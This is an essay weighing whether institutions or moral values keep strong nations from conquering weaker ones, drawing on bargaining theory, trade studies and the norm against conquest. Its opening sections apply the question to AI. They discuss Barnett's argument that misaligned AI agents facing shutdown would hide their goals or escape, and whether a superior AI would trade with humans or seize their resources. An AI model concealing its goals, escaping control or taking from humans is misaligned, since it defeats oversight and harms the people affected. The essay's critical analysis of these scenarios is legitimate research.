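# Institutions or moral values: what makes powerful groups cooperate with weaker ones instead of dominating them

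## The question and how evidence could answer it

A group that is much stronger than another can often take what the weaker group has, as in conquest, slavery and forced labour. Yet strong groups also buy from, hire and sign treaties with people they could overpower, and sometimes give them legal rights. Social scientists explain this restraint in two broad ways. One is that laws, sanctions and the profits of exchange can make taking a worse choice than trading. The other is that members of the strong group believe they have moral obligations to the weaker one. This old dispute has lately become part of the argument over AI systems that may grow more powerful than the people who built them.

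Suppose a small country owns a gas field near its border with a large country. The large country's army could occupy the field within a week, but its energy company signs a twenty-year contract and pays the market price. Why does the large country buy the gas instead of seizing the field?

An economist might answer that occupation is expensive. Soldiers have to guard the pipelines, the engineers leave, other governments impose sanctions, and every other neighbour starts buying weapons. The contract costs money too, but less. The great strength of this institutional answer is that it holds even if nobody in the large country's government cares about the small country. It can account for peace between peoples who despise each other, and for a government that pays one neighbour while it invades another. It also implies that the contract is in danger if occupation becomes cheap.

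The moral answer starts from a gap in the institutional account. Sanctions work only if somebody imposes them, and courts work only if judges do their jobs even when a bribe would pay better. The large country's own parliament could void the contract tomorrow. So it seems that some people must keep the rules even though nobody makes them. On this view, the cabinet never calculated whether invading was worthwhile, much as most people never calculate whether to burgle the house next door. Ministers, soldiers and voters assume that the gas belongs to the neighbour, and if they assumed the opposite, no treaty would hold for long. A defender of the institutional answer can reply that each official keeps the rules because other officials, who are held to the rules in the same way, would punish a breach, so nobody needs a moral motive. Whether real societies work this way is an empirical question.

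### How the question reached the AI debate

Matthew Barnett (2024) defends the institutional answer for AI in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected AI agents that plan and act on their own to appear within roughly a decade. He thought some would be misaligned, meaning that they would pursue goals that the humans they affect do not share. At first these systems would be too weak to seize power, but if their owners could modify them or shut them down at any moment, they would have good reason to hide their goals or escape. Barnett proposed giving them a limited set of private-law rights (to own property, make contracts and sue for harm) so that they could pursue their goals in the open. He wanted to keep technical controls on AI and thought some rights would be unwise to grant. He later co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, so he has a commercial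 interest in AI's rapid development.

In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that competent agents will look for ways to deceive each other whenever they want different things. Barnett answered with the general claim about peace that underlies the proposal: deception and conflict "depend on the social structures in which these agents are embedded". He pointed out that people also want different things and mostly live together without violence. He then considered an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, a stock example of an alien goal. Theft or fraud would expose the system to imprisonment or deactivation, and it could not make paperclips if it were deactivated. If it may own property and trade, it does better by buying them.

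Barnett himself said that the claim does not cover an agent that wants to steal for the sake of stealing, though he thought such agents would be a small minority. He also said that the paperclip example assumes a system of about human ability, which the police could catch. In April 2024, he had already listed the views that made him more optimistic about AI than most people in the effective altruism movement. One was that misaligned systems would probably take jobs and campaign for legal rights instead of overthrowing governments.

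Barnett has also argued that when one group is far more powerful than another, the barrier to trade is usually coordination, not the difference in power. He was responding to the common argument that a far superior AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. In his example, humans would gladly give mosquitoes stored animal blood in return for an end to bites and tropical disease, and the mosquitoes would gain a steady food supply. No such deal exists because mosquitoes cannot communicate or make commitments.

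Barnett's argument is a fair reply to the crude view that the strong always exterminate the weak, but it is less effective against the more common historical danger of exploitation. A strong group that can communicate with a weaker one can trade with it, but can also give it orders, tax it and force it to work. The argument also rests on relative cost. Barnett held that feeding mosquitoes would be cheaper than eradicating them, and that anyone who expects technology to reverse this should explain why. By his own reasoning, then, the peace lasts only as long as it remains cheaper than eradication.

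Another participant in the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom* offered historical evidence. After Europe's wars of religion, guarantees of religious liberty let people with incompatible beliefs live under one government. Drug cartels, by contrast, cannot ask the state to protect their stock, so they are more likely to protect it with violence. But a trade without courts may attract people who are already willing to kill, in which case their values explain part of the violence. Comparing how the same people behave with courts and then without them would help separate the effects of institutions and values.

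Not everyone chooses between institutions and values. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, MacAskill wants developers to train superintelligent systems to be very averse to risk, to pay them for their work, and to build institutions for coexistence. Payment and institutions change what an AI system gains by cooperating, while training for risk aversion changes its preferences but doesn't necessarily make it care about anyone.

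### Institutions, cultural incentives and moral values

An institution is a rule of conduct together with the means that enforce it, such as a law with courts or a treaty with sanctions. A cultural incentive is a gain or loss of reputation, standing or companionship that comes from how others respond to an act. If the large country seized the gas field, a tribunal that froze its foreign assets would be part of an institution, while foreign leaders who stopped inviting its president to dinner would supply a cultural incentive. Both institutions and cultural incentives can influence people who care only about themselves.

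The moral values of the powerful are the things the stronger party cares about for their own sake, including the welfare or rights of the weaker party, whether or not the stronger party benefits. An internalised norm is a rule that people follow because they think it is right, even when nobody would punish them for breaking it. Someone can have one without the other. For example, an official may refuse to break a contract with people across the border because he considers contracts sacred, even though he doesn't care about those people.

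Domination means taking by force, or by law made without the weaker party's consent, what the stronger party could have got by agreement. The definition includes law because powerful groups seldom need to keep using violence once they control the legislature. They can then take land or wages through regular procedures, backed by courts and police. Institutions in the sense just given can therefore enforce domination as readily as they prevent it, so the institutional answer needs to specify which rules matter and who had a say in them.

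Trade between a strong country and a weaker one does not prove restraint. The strong country may have chosen to buy instead of conquer, or it may have conquered first and then bought on terms it had set. A 2008 post on the economics site Econlib quoted a study which found that empires increased trade through common languages, currency unions, customs unions and preferential tariffs. The post concluded that trade and military hegemony appear to be complements, although libertarians would like them to be substitutes.

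Values and institutions are hard to separate because each helps to produce the other. Laws need people to propose them, vote for them and pay for their enforcement, and some of those people act from conviction. Laws also shape what people believe is right. Barnett argued that property rights, contract law and financial institutions spread because they worked, and that people came to feel bound by the matching norms only afterwards. If that is the usual order, a moral conviction may have grown out of an earlier incentive. But Barnett offered this as a general account of cultural evolution, without dated cases, and the opposite order is just as easy to imagine. A minority might come to think a practice wrong, win an election and pass a law that restrains people who never shared the conviction.

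People's stated motives are only limited evidence of their real ones. A government that benefits from peace has good reason to say it acts on principle, and a campaigner who objects to a practice on principle may tell a sceptical parliament that abolishing it will save money.

One group's moral values can also act as an incentive for someone else. If voters in the large country think it wrong to rob neighbours, a president who wants to be re-elected has a reason not to do it, even if that president is completely cynical. Much of what looks like purely institutional restraint on a ruler could therefore be other people's morality, enforced through elections, boycotts and juries.

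### Fearon's bargaining model of war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the institutional answer a precise form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Barnett cited in support of his claim. Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. Whatever division of the spoils a war would produce, both sides could have agreed on a similar division beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed.

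Suppose the gas field yields 100 units of value and each side wants all of it. The large country would win a war with probability 0.9, and the winner takes everything. Each side loses 5 units by fighting, whether or not it wins. The large country can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 from fighting, and the small country 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. Together they expect 90, because the war destroys 10.

Now suppose the two countries can bargain instead of fighting. The large country prefers a deal to war if it gets more than 85. The small country prefers a deal if it keeps more than 5, which leaves less than 95 for the large country. Both therefore do better than war under any deal that gives the large country between 85 and 95. These deals make up the bargaining range. War is each side's outside option, the best it can get if it refuses the deal on offer. In general, if the strong side wins with probability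 *p*, the range runs from 100*p* minus the strong side's cost of war up to 100*p* plus the weak side's cost.

This reasoning doesn't rely on shared values. The two governments want exactly opposite things and one is nine times as likely to win a war, yet there is still a peaceful deal that both prefer to war. To that extent the model supports Barnett. But it doesn't guarantee that the deal is good for the weaker country, which gets somewhere between 5 and 15, and barely more than 5 if the large country can make a final offer and walk away.

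The weak side's share also depends on how much harm it can do, as a few variations show.

| Strong side's chance of winning | War's cost to strong side | War's cost to weak side | Strong side's expected result from war | Weak side's expected result from war | Weak side's possible share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 5 | 5 to 30 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 5 | 89 | 5 | 5 to 11 |
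| 0.99 | 1 | 5 | 98 | −4 | 0 to 2 |

There is peace in every row. In the top row, the small country has allies or a population that will sabotage the pipelines, and it may keep as much as 30. In the bottom row, it can do almost nothing, and fighting would leave it worse off than surrender, so it accepts any offer, including zero.

Barnett has two replies that soften this. The first is that the total may grow, so a small share of a vastly richer economy could exceed everything the weaker party owned before. He expected humans to secure at least something like a comfortable retirement. That is possible, but the bottom row allows a share of zero, in which case a larger total would not help. His second reply is that a group becomes less worth harming as it becomes easier to harm, because it no longer stands in anybody's way, as with hunter-gatherers today, who rarely obstruct anyone's plans.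 This reply works when the weaker party has nothing the stronger one wants, but not when the weaker party is a country with a gas field.

Both sides can gain from trade, and this can improve the weak side's position because the strong side loses its gains if fighting stops the trade. How much this helps depends on how large those gains are compared with what the strong side could seize. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain even though the AI needs less energy to make either good. But if the AI could seize the 10,000 joules that the human put into the video, it could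 make 500 videos. Trade alone would restrain a selfish AI here only if seizing the energy used up nearly all of it.

Since a deal always exists on paper, Fearon had to explain why bargains fail, and he gave three reasons.

The first obstacle to a deal is private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose the small country has hidden weapons that raise its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.3. It now expects 25 from war and will refuse anything less. The large country still thinks the chance is 0.1 and will concede at most 15. The small country could announce its true strength, but it would say the same thing if it were bluffing, and showing the weapons might help the large country destroy them. So the two may fight even though a deal was available.

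The next reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. Suppose both governments can see that in ten years they will be in the situation shown in the table's bottom row. The large country offers the small one 15 for ever, and may mean it today. But in ten years it will be able to insist on 98 or more, and no court will be able to hold it to its offer. The small country can expect 5 from fighting now and a share of at most 2 later, so it may decide to fight while it still has a chance. A large enough payment in advance could prevent this, if the large country can afford it and the small country can keep it safe.

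Finally, the prize may be indivisible, like a throne or a holy site. Fearon gave this reason less weight than the others because governments can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

Institutions can help with all of these failures. Inspectors reduce private information, and courts or allies can make a growing power keep its promises. Shared values might help with some of them too, since a government that cares about its neighbour is easier to trust with more power, provided the neighbour can tell that the care is real.

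### Three tests

Fearon's model takes each side's aims as given, but moral values are easy to add, and adding them shows why a peaceful outcome alone reveals little about its cause. In the example with the 85-to-95 range, an international sanction worth 10 would lower the value of war to a selfish government from 85 to 75, so it would accept as little as 75. A government that faces no sanction but values each unit its neighbour receives at half a unit of its own would accept the same amount. War is worth 85 + 2.5 = 87.5 to it, and a peaceful split of 75 to 25 is worth 75 + 12.5, also 87.5. An observer who sees the small country keep 20 cannot tell whether a sanction or concern for the neighbour restrained the government.

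If the sanction is repealed, though, the selfish government goes back to insisting on 85, while the caring one still settles for 75. Three kinds of change can help us tell the two motives apart, whether the case is a gas contract, a wage or a marriage law.

**What happens when payoffs or power change and values do not?** If restraint rests on incentives, it should weaken soon after the strong side finds an easier or safer way to take, and recover when taking becomes harder or riskier again. If it rests on moral values, it should largely hold. Sudden changes, such as a new weapon, a lost ally or a jump in the price of land, make the best evidence because convictions rarely shift in a year. Over a generation the test is weaker, since people who profit from a practice tend to find reasons to approve of it. Barnett's remark about cheating with ChatGPT describes a sudden change of this kind. The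 tool made cheating easy and effective, and cheating became common among students whose morals had presumably not changed much that term. However, he gave no figures, and cheating at school is very different from dispossessing a people.

Evidence for the moral answer would come from cases where values changed but payoffs did not. In these cases, the strong side came to see the weaker one differently and then gave up something it could have kept, at a real loss to itself. A reform that arrives just as the old practice stops being profitable is weak evidence, even if the reformers were sincere. One also has to check who bore the loss and whose values changed, because a legislature may lose nothing by abolishing someone else's privilege, and voters who have changed their minds can force the hand of politicians who have not.

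One way to separate the effects of institutions from those of moral values is to look at how a powerful group behaves after enforcement stops. An internalised norm should outlast the law that taught it. But a group may also keep the rule because neighbours still gossip, customers could leave, or inspectors are expected back next year. The strongest evidence of an internalised norm is therefore that a group keeps the rule for a long time when it could break it secretly, profitably and without punishment. Records of such restraint are scarce. A collapse is easier to interpret. If a strong group begins taking from a weaker one within months of the last soldier's or judge's departure, the law was the main reason for its earlier restraint, whatever values it professed.

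## Large and small nations

Strong states often conquered weaker ones outright before 1945 but have rarely done so since. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Fazal (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By her count, a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, for a total of more than forty, when the world had about a third as many states as it does today. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. In her book *State Death*, Fazal notes that nearly half the states that existed in 1816 no longer do.

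In *State Death in the International System*, a statistical study of which states died and when, Fazal (2004) found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival might have been content to leave the buffer alone, but neither could trust the other not to take it. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the small country as the prize instead of a party to the bargain. Fazal also found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945.

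Annexation became rare, with exceptions such as North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, which a coalition led by the United States reversed. But strong states continued to dominate weak ones without annexing them. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government but claimed no land, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Fazal counts some occupations of this kind, including the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths, although borders did not change.

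Annexation did not stop altogether either. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) compiled a more complete list of conquest attempts and found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas today they are more likely to seize a small area and try to avoid war. They tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, gambling that the owner will not fight for them. Seizures of small territories with these features have not declined, so Altman concluded that the danger of war is what holds states back.

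### Does trade restrain the strong?

The best-known institutional explanation for the decline of conquest is trade. War interrupts trade, so a government that profits from trade with a neighbour has more to lose by attacking it. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested this in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997). For each year from 1950 to 1985, they recorded whether pairs of countries that shared a border or included a major power had a militarised dispute, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They then estimated whether trade predicted disputes after allowing for democracy, alliances, economic growth, relative strength and whether the two countries shared a border.

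The measure of dependence was a country's trade with its partner divided by its national income. Each pair of countries received the lower of its two figures as its score, because the less dependent government is freer to use force. Pairs with higher scores had fewer disputes, and so did pairs of democracies.

Oneal and Russett scored each pair of countries by the trade dependence of the less dependent one. Suppose a large country has a national income of 10,000, a small one has an income of 100, and trade between them is worth 30. That trade equals 30 percent of the small country's income but only 0.3 percent of the large one's, so the pair scores 0.3 percent. On this measure, a small country gains hardly any protection from depending on a large one, though trade may well keep countries of similar size, such as France and Germany, at peace.

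Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) examined trade and conflict between pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938. It measured each country's trade with its partner as a share of its total trade, then used these shares to calculate how important the relationship was to both countries and how equal their dependence was. If a large country does 2 percent of its trade with a small one, and the small one does 60 percent of its trade with the large one, the equality score is 1 − (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.42. Equal shares would score 1. Barbieri found that pairs with extensive trade ties were more likely to have militarised disputes, though the ties made little difference to whether they went to war. Equal dependence offered the best hope of peace, but very extensive ties tended to cancel that benefit.

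Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A nearly closed economy that sells its few exports to one neighbour looks very dependent in Barbieri's data but hardly dependent in Oneal and Russett's, because it would lose little income if the trade stopped. The periods also differ. All of Oneal and Russett's years fall after 1945, when conquest was already rare for other reasons, while Barbieri's include the scramble for colonies and the approach to the Second World War. Her results are therefore more relevant to whether trade could restrain strong nations without a rule against conquest.

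*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, distinguishes trade between two countries from each country's openness to the rest of the world. In the gas-field example of the previous section, war was worth 85 to the large country. Suppose it also earns 12 from trading with its small neighbour. If war would destroy all 12, the large country will accept any share of the gas above 73, so the small country could keep as much as 27. But if the large country could replace 9 of the 12 by trading with others, it will insist on at least 82, leaving the small country at most 18. In the paper's model, wars start because each government is unsure of the other's strength, and a wider range of divisions that both would accept leaves more room for error.

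Their data on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 fitted both predictions. Countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, and countries that were more open to world trade were more likely to fight. The effects were largest among countries close together. A small country therefore can't assume that a more connected world economy makes it safer. Globalisation gives its powerful neighbour other suppliers, although it may also give the small country other customers and friends.

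Reverse causation is a problem for all these studies. Firms avoid investing where they expect a war, and governments restrict trade with countries they consider enemies. Countries at peace could therefore trade more with each other even if trade did nothing to prevent war. Using the previous year's trade to predict this year's disputes helps only a little, because firms can anticipate disputes more than a year ahead.

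Later researchers tried to estimate both effects together. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny used one equation for how conflict affects trade and another for how trade affects conflict. They found that conflict reduced trade, but trade no longer reduced conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that this model had not properly accounted for the countries' size and the distance between them. Large neighbours trade a lot and also have more occasions to fight, so leaving out size and distance can hide a peaceful effect of trade. When they included both, they found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig used instrumental variables, which are influences on trade that should affect war only through trade. The method is sound if such influences exist, but almost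 anything that changes trade between two countries might also change their politics.

Trade probably makes fighting between neighbours somewhat less likely, but this result can disappear when the control variables change, so it can't explain a change as large as the near end of state death. The colonial record also counts against trade as the explanation. According to Fazal, African and Asian countries that had signed commercial deals with France or Britain were more likely to die in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted French or British embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later took all three. The missions may not have protected anyone, though, because empires may have sent diplomats to places they had already decided not to conquer.

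### How trade can become control

A large country can also use trade to get its way. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade adds to a state's power. It supplies goods useful in war, which he called the supply effect, and it lets the state threaten to stop trading, which he called the influence effect. The threat is powerful when the partner would struggle to replace the trade, and it costs the state little when the partner is small.

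Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for under 2 percent of Germany's. Germany had built this position partly by buying crops at above world-market prices, but it paid into accounts that the sellers could spend only on German goods. It also encouraged farmers to grow crops that had few other buyers. Exporters and landowners who had come to rely on German orders then had a strong reason to press their own governments to stay on good terms with Germany.

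This case suggests that gains from trade are poor evidence of a fair relationship. The Bulgarian farmer was better off with the contract, and nobody forced him to sign it. But each year of trade left his country with worse alternatives to trading with Germany, because its orchards and railways served only that customer. Germany could later ask for political concessions that it could not have obtained at the start. In terms of Fearon's model, the small country accepted a weaker bargaining position in the future in exchange for a larger immediate share.

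Dependence did not reliably keep the German army away either. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in March 1941, and Yugoslavia, which also traded heavily with Germany, joined the same month. Two days later, officers in Belgrade overthrew the government, and Germany invaded within two weeks. Yugoslavia's dependence had given Germany influence, but no reason for restraint when that influence failed. A small country is in a better position if it can spread its trade among several large partners, so it may sensibly turn down the best price to do so.

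### Did conquest stop paying?

Another version of the institutional answer is that conquest died out because it became unprofitable. Nineteenth-century conquerors gained farmland and mines. On this view, a modern conqueror would gain less, because banks and factories need willing workers and foreign customers.

Peter Liberman tested part of this claim in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) by asking whether occupiers of industrial economies had extracted more than they spent on holding them. His cases included Germany's occupation of western Europe in the Second World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire in north-east Asia and Soviet control of eastern Europe. The German occupations were very profitable. Factories cannot be hidden, most workers need their wages, and an occupier can use a modern state's records of who owns what. Industrial development had made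 these societies easier to exploit, as long as the occupier was ruthless.

That condition makes Liberman's book important to both sides of the dispute over values. In the Ruhr, where miners and railwaymen refused to cooperate, the French took much less than the Germans later took from France. The French were not prepared to use the same terror. The profit from conquest therefore depended partly on what the conqueror was willing to do to people. If a modern democracy finds that occupation does not pay, the reason may be that its soldiers and voters won't accept mass executions. Occupation would then be unprofitable because of the moral values of the powerful.

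Liberman measured the profits of ruling a defeated country, not the overall gain or loss from the war. Germany gained a great deal from occupied France, but the occupation helped to widen the war, which Germany then lost. His cases also could not settle whether conquering a more advanced economy would be profitable. Stephen Brooks argued in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that companies now spread production across many countries and rely more on knowledge, so a conqueror would often capture only one stage of production. This seems right for a microchip designer but much less so for a gas field. Consistent with this, Jonathan Markowitz and colleagues found that states that are more economically developed or less dependent on natural resources are less likely to make territorial claims.

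Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the material nor the ethnic value of territory explains most escalations since 1945, which suggests that profit does not drive most of the land seizures that still occur. They argued that the people who order these seizures often want to be seen ordering them, and that the seizures often stem from career incentives within the armed forces. An officer may win promotion for capturing a hill that brings his country nothing. In such a case, the benefits that matter go to individuals inside the strong state, so a calculation of the national interest will miss them.

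Conquest has also become harder to profit from in other ways. A war among great powers with nuclear weapons could do more damage than any gain would justify, and nationalism has made populations harder to govern from abroad. Fazal found that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 were later restored, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones were. She also noted that trade gave countries access to each other's resources without force. The commercial explanation may therefore be stronger in this form than in the statistics on pairs of countries. A government may hold back from invading a country because it can buy oil anywhere, rather than because it fears losing that country's business.

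### The ban on conquest

In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), Mark Zacher proposed a different cause, a norm he defined as "the proscription that force should not be used to alter interstate boundaries". He listed territorial wars since 1648 and found that about 80 percent of those before 1945 led to a transfer of territory, compared with about 30 percent afterwards. He found no major successful seizure after 1976. Zacher traced the norm through the League of Nations, the United Nations Charter and the founding documents of regional organisations. He argued that both belief and interest produced it, because Western democracies came to see conquest as a violation of self-determination and a cause of great wars, and most newly independent states wanted protection from their neighbours.

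*The Internationalists* (2017), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, dates the change to 1928, when governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact and renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Before the pact, they argue, the law favoured the aggressor. A state that had been wronged, or said it had, could go to war for compensation and keep the land it took, while a neutral country that imposed sanctions on one side was violating its duties. Once war was illegal, conquest no longer gave a state legal ownership of the land it took, and other countries were free to punish the conqueror. Hathaway and Shapiro call the main method of enforcement outcasting, or shutting a lawbreaker out of the benefits of cooperation. It can work without a world police force if enough countries refuse to trade with the offender or recognise its new border.

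The obvious objection is that Japan, Italy and Germany broke the pact within about a decade of signing it. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that other states refused to recognize many of these conquests and that the victors of 1945 returned most of the land. But the Allies first had to win the war, and the Soviet Union kept much of what it had taken. It's hard to know how much the pact would have mattered if the Axis had won.

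Altman rejected the norm explanation because of his new data. A ban on altering borders by force covers an uninhabited island as much as a capital city, so if the ban had caused the decline in conquest, small seizures should have become rare too. He argues that conquest declined because war declined, and that most of the evidence that the norm suppressed either one disappears in the fuller record. Small seizures don't rule out the norm by themselves, since breaches of a rule are usually small. Shoplifting is more common than bank robbery even in a country where nearly everybody believes in property. But the targets in Altman's data are those where the owner was least likely to fight, the ones a state would choose if it feared only retaliation.

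Another critic, Goettlich (2025), disputed the history. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* showed that European empires took no territory from each other's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914, while they were conquering much of Africa and Asia. One data set he used lists eighteen wars within Europe during that century and none between European empires over colonies, although wars over colonies had been frequent in the previous century.

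Goettlich attributed the contrast to the idea of civilisation. European lawyers regarded each other's governments as members of a legal community and placed most of the peoples they conquered outside it. The liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill held that nothing done to what he called a barbarous people could violate the law of nations. Europeans also had a self-interested reason to keep peace with each other in Africa. The settlers there were few, and they feared that a war among Europeans would encourage the people they ruled to rebel, as people in both German and British East Africa had done in 1905. When war broke out in 1914, some colonial officials and a settlers' newspaper in British Kenya tried to keep Africa out of it.

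Rules among strong nations do not necessarily protect weaker ones. Britain and France had law, shared values and large gains from cooperation, and they used that cooperation partly to divide other people's land in an orderly way. The rule against conquest helped a weaker people only when others counted them as a state.

### A rule that states enforce or one that they believe in?

Fazal acknowledged that governments obey the ban on conquest for different reasons. Some don't want more land, and others think stable borders serve their interests. Some fear punishment, and some have internalised the rule so deeply that they can't conceive of breaking it. She described the ban's roots as more strategic and self-interested than those of, for example, the norm against genocide.

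The American record fits that description. President Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity after the First World War, when the United States had finished expanding across the continent and had little more to gain by conquest. He supported independence for the Poles but ignored the pleas of Egyptians and Indians. Franklin Roosevelt seems to have upheld the principle even when it put him at a disadvantage, since he was willing to delay an alliance with the Soviet Union because Moscow wanted him to accept its seizure of the Baltic states. Yet he had earlier been ready to recognise Germany's conquest of Austria if that would limit war in Europe.

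African governments give a better example of a rule that lasted without a great power behind it. Most inherited colonial borders that cut across peoples and kingdoms, and most were too weak to police them. Each had grievances against its neighbours, but each also had regions that might secede. If one government reopened the question of borders, all of them might lose territory. In 1964 the Organization of African Unity committed its members to the borders they had at independence. When Russia was about to invade Ukraine in 2022, Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council that Africans had chosen to follow the rules "not because our borders satisfied us" but because they wanted peace. His speech had moral force, and the arrangement also served the interests of nearly every government that joined it. But the countries it bound were all roughly equally weak, so we can't learn much from it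 about what restrains a country that has nothing to fear from its neighbours.

If people held the norm as a deep conviction, their support for it should not depend much on whether somebody else had just broken it. Deniz Aksoy, Ted Enamorado and Tony Zirui Yang tested this in a survey in China. Respondents prompted to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to say that using force against Taiwan would be morally justified. Survey answers are not decisions to invade, but the result suggests that people's moral views about borders depend partly on what powerful states appear to get away with.

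### Ukraine, Greenland and Venezuela

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the clearest attempt to absorb a recognised state since Iraq invaded Kuwait. President Vladimir Putin had been saying since 2008 that Ukraine was not really a state. This resembles the reasoning of the old empires, which could respect the rule against conquest among themselves while conquering others to whom they claimed it did not apply. In September 2022, Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian provinces after holding referendums under military occupation. A government with no regard for the rule would have had little reason to hold referendums, but Russia's concern with appearing to follow it did not stop Russia from taking the land.

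Other states did enforce the ban, but only partly. The General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5. Western governments imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons, but none sent an army to expel the invader, as a coalition had done for Kuwait. Russia, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Fazal thought the weak response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had probably emboldened Putin, who then badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance. On that account, Putin misjudged the consequences of invading, and a government restrained only by fear of consequences will sometimes make such mistakes.

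Refusing to recognise conquered territory is the part of the punishment that demands least of other countries, but even that is now in doubt. A peace plan that the United States circulated in November 2025 would have recognised Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as de facto Russian. Just Security noted that the International Court of Justice held in a 2024 opinion that even the United Nations has a duty not to recognise the results of serious breaches of this kind. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted by wars of conquest if Moscow keeps part of Ukraine, particularly with international recognition.

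The United States had done more than any other state to enforce the rule, but its president now openly questioned it. In 2025 Donald Trump spoke of acquiring Greenland, the Panama Canal and Canada. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) treated these threats as a challenge to the principle that the pact of 1928 had established. *Revisionism reconsidered*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, reported a related fear that the United States, once the main obstacle to border changes, now wanted them itself.

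Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, an American ally, and has fewer than 60,000 inhabitants, who could not have resisted an American landing. In January 2026, several European governments sent small military contingents to the island. Trump then announced tariffs on eight European countries, to last until they agreed to let the United States buy Greenland. European leaders discussed retaliation, and American share prices fell sharply. On 21 January, Trump said he would not use force. He then announced the outline of an Arctic security agreement with the head of NATO and dropped the tariffs. The United States already had a base on Greenland and, under a 1951 treaty, broad rights to expand its military presence there, so conquest would have added little that it couldn't get by asking.

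Venezuela fared differently. On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said that the United States would run the country for a time and that American companies would rebuild its oil industry. The United States claimed no Venezuelan territory and left much of Maduro's government in place under his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, but demanded her cooperation, particularly over oil. The operation resembles the invasions of Hungary and Cambodia more than the annexation of Crimea. It also shows that the ban on conquest offers little protection when a strong state can get what it wants by controlling another country's government without taking its territory.

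### The three tests applied

The decline in conquest after 1945 is a poor test of whether payoffs or values restrain powerful nations, because too much changed at once. Within a few years the world acquired nuclear weapons, the United Nations Charter, an open trading system and a dominant power that wanted no more land. Each has advocates who credit it with the decline, and the dates can't show which was responsible.

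Comparisons among the years since 1945 are more useful because the ban was in force throughout. Altman found that seizures continued where the risk of war was low, as the institutional answer predicts. David Carter and Scott Abramson found a similar pattern over time, with states making more territorial claims when the leading powers are weak or distracted. But incentives have more trouble explaining the security of countries that could barely fight. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and none of its neighbours has absorbed it. Perhaps they feared the United States or didn't want Costa Rica enough. Or perhaps they never considered annexing the whole country, as the moral answer would suggest.

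The best candidate for a change in values without a change in payoffs is the extension of the rule against conquest to more peoples. Nineteenth-century empires already understood that they shouldn't take each other's land, but they did not think this applied to places such as the Punjab. By 1945 the law prohibited conquest between all states, and over the next thirty years most colonies became states. Many Europeans had stopped believing that racial rank entitled them to rule others, and it's hard to imagine a universal ban without that change.

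The payoffs of holding colonies were also changing, though. Colonial peoples were demanding independence and sometimes fighting for it, the war had left Britain and France nearly bankrupt, and both superpowers opposed the old empires for their own reasons. Neither Fazal's record of state death nor the studies of the norm include a case that separates moral values from such pressures, in which a strong state gave up a profitable, peaceful colony because it had come to see the inhabitants as equals.

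**When enforcement weakened.** Doubts about American protection did not immediately lead to widespread attempts to seize territory. In 2025, about four in five pairs of neighbouring states had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Most governments may therefore have no wish to conquer their neighbours. That counts against the view that every border depended on fear of a great power, although a year or two is a short time to judge by.

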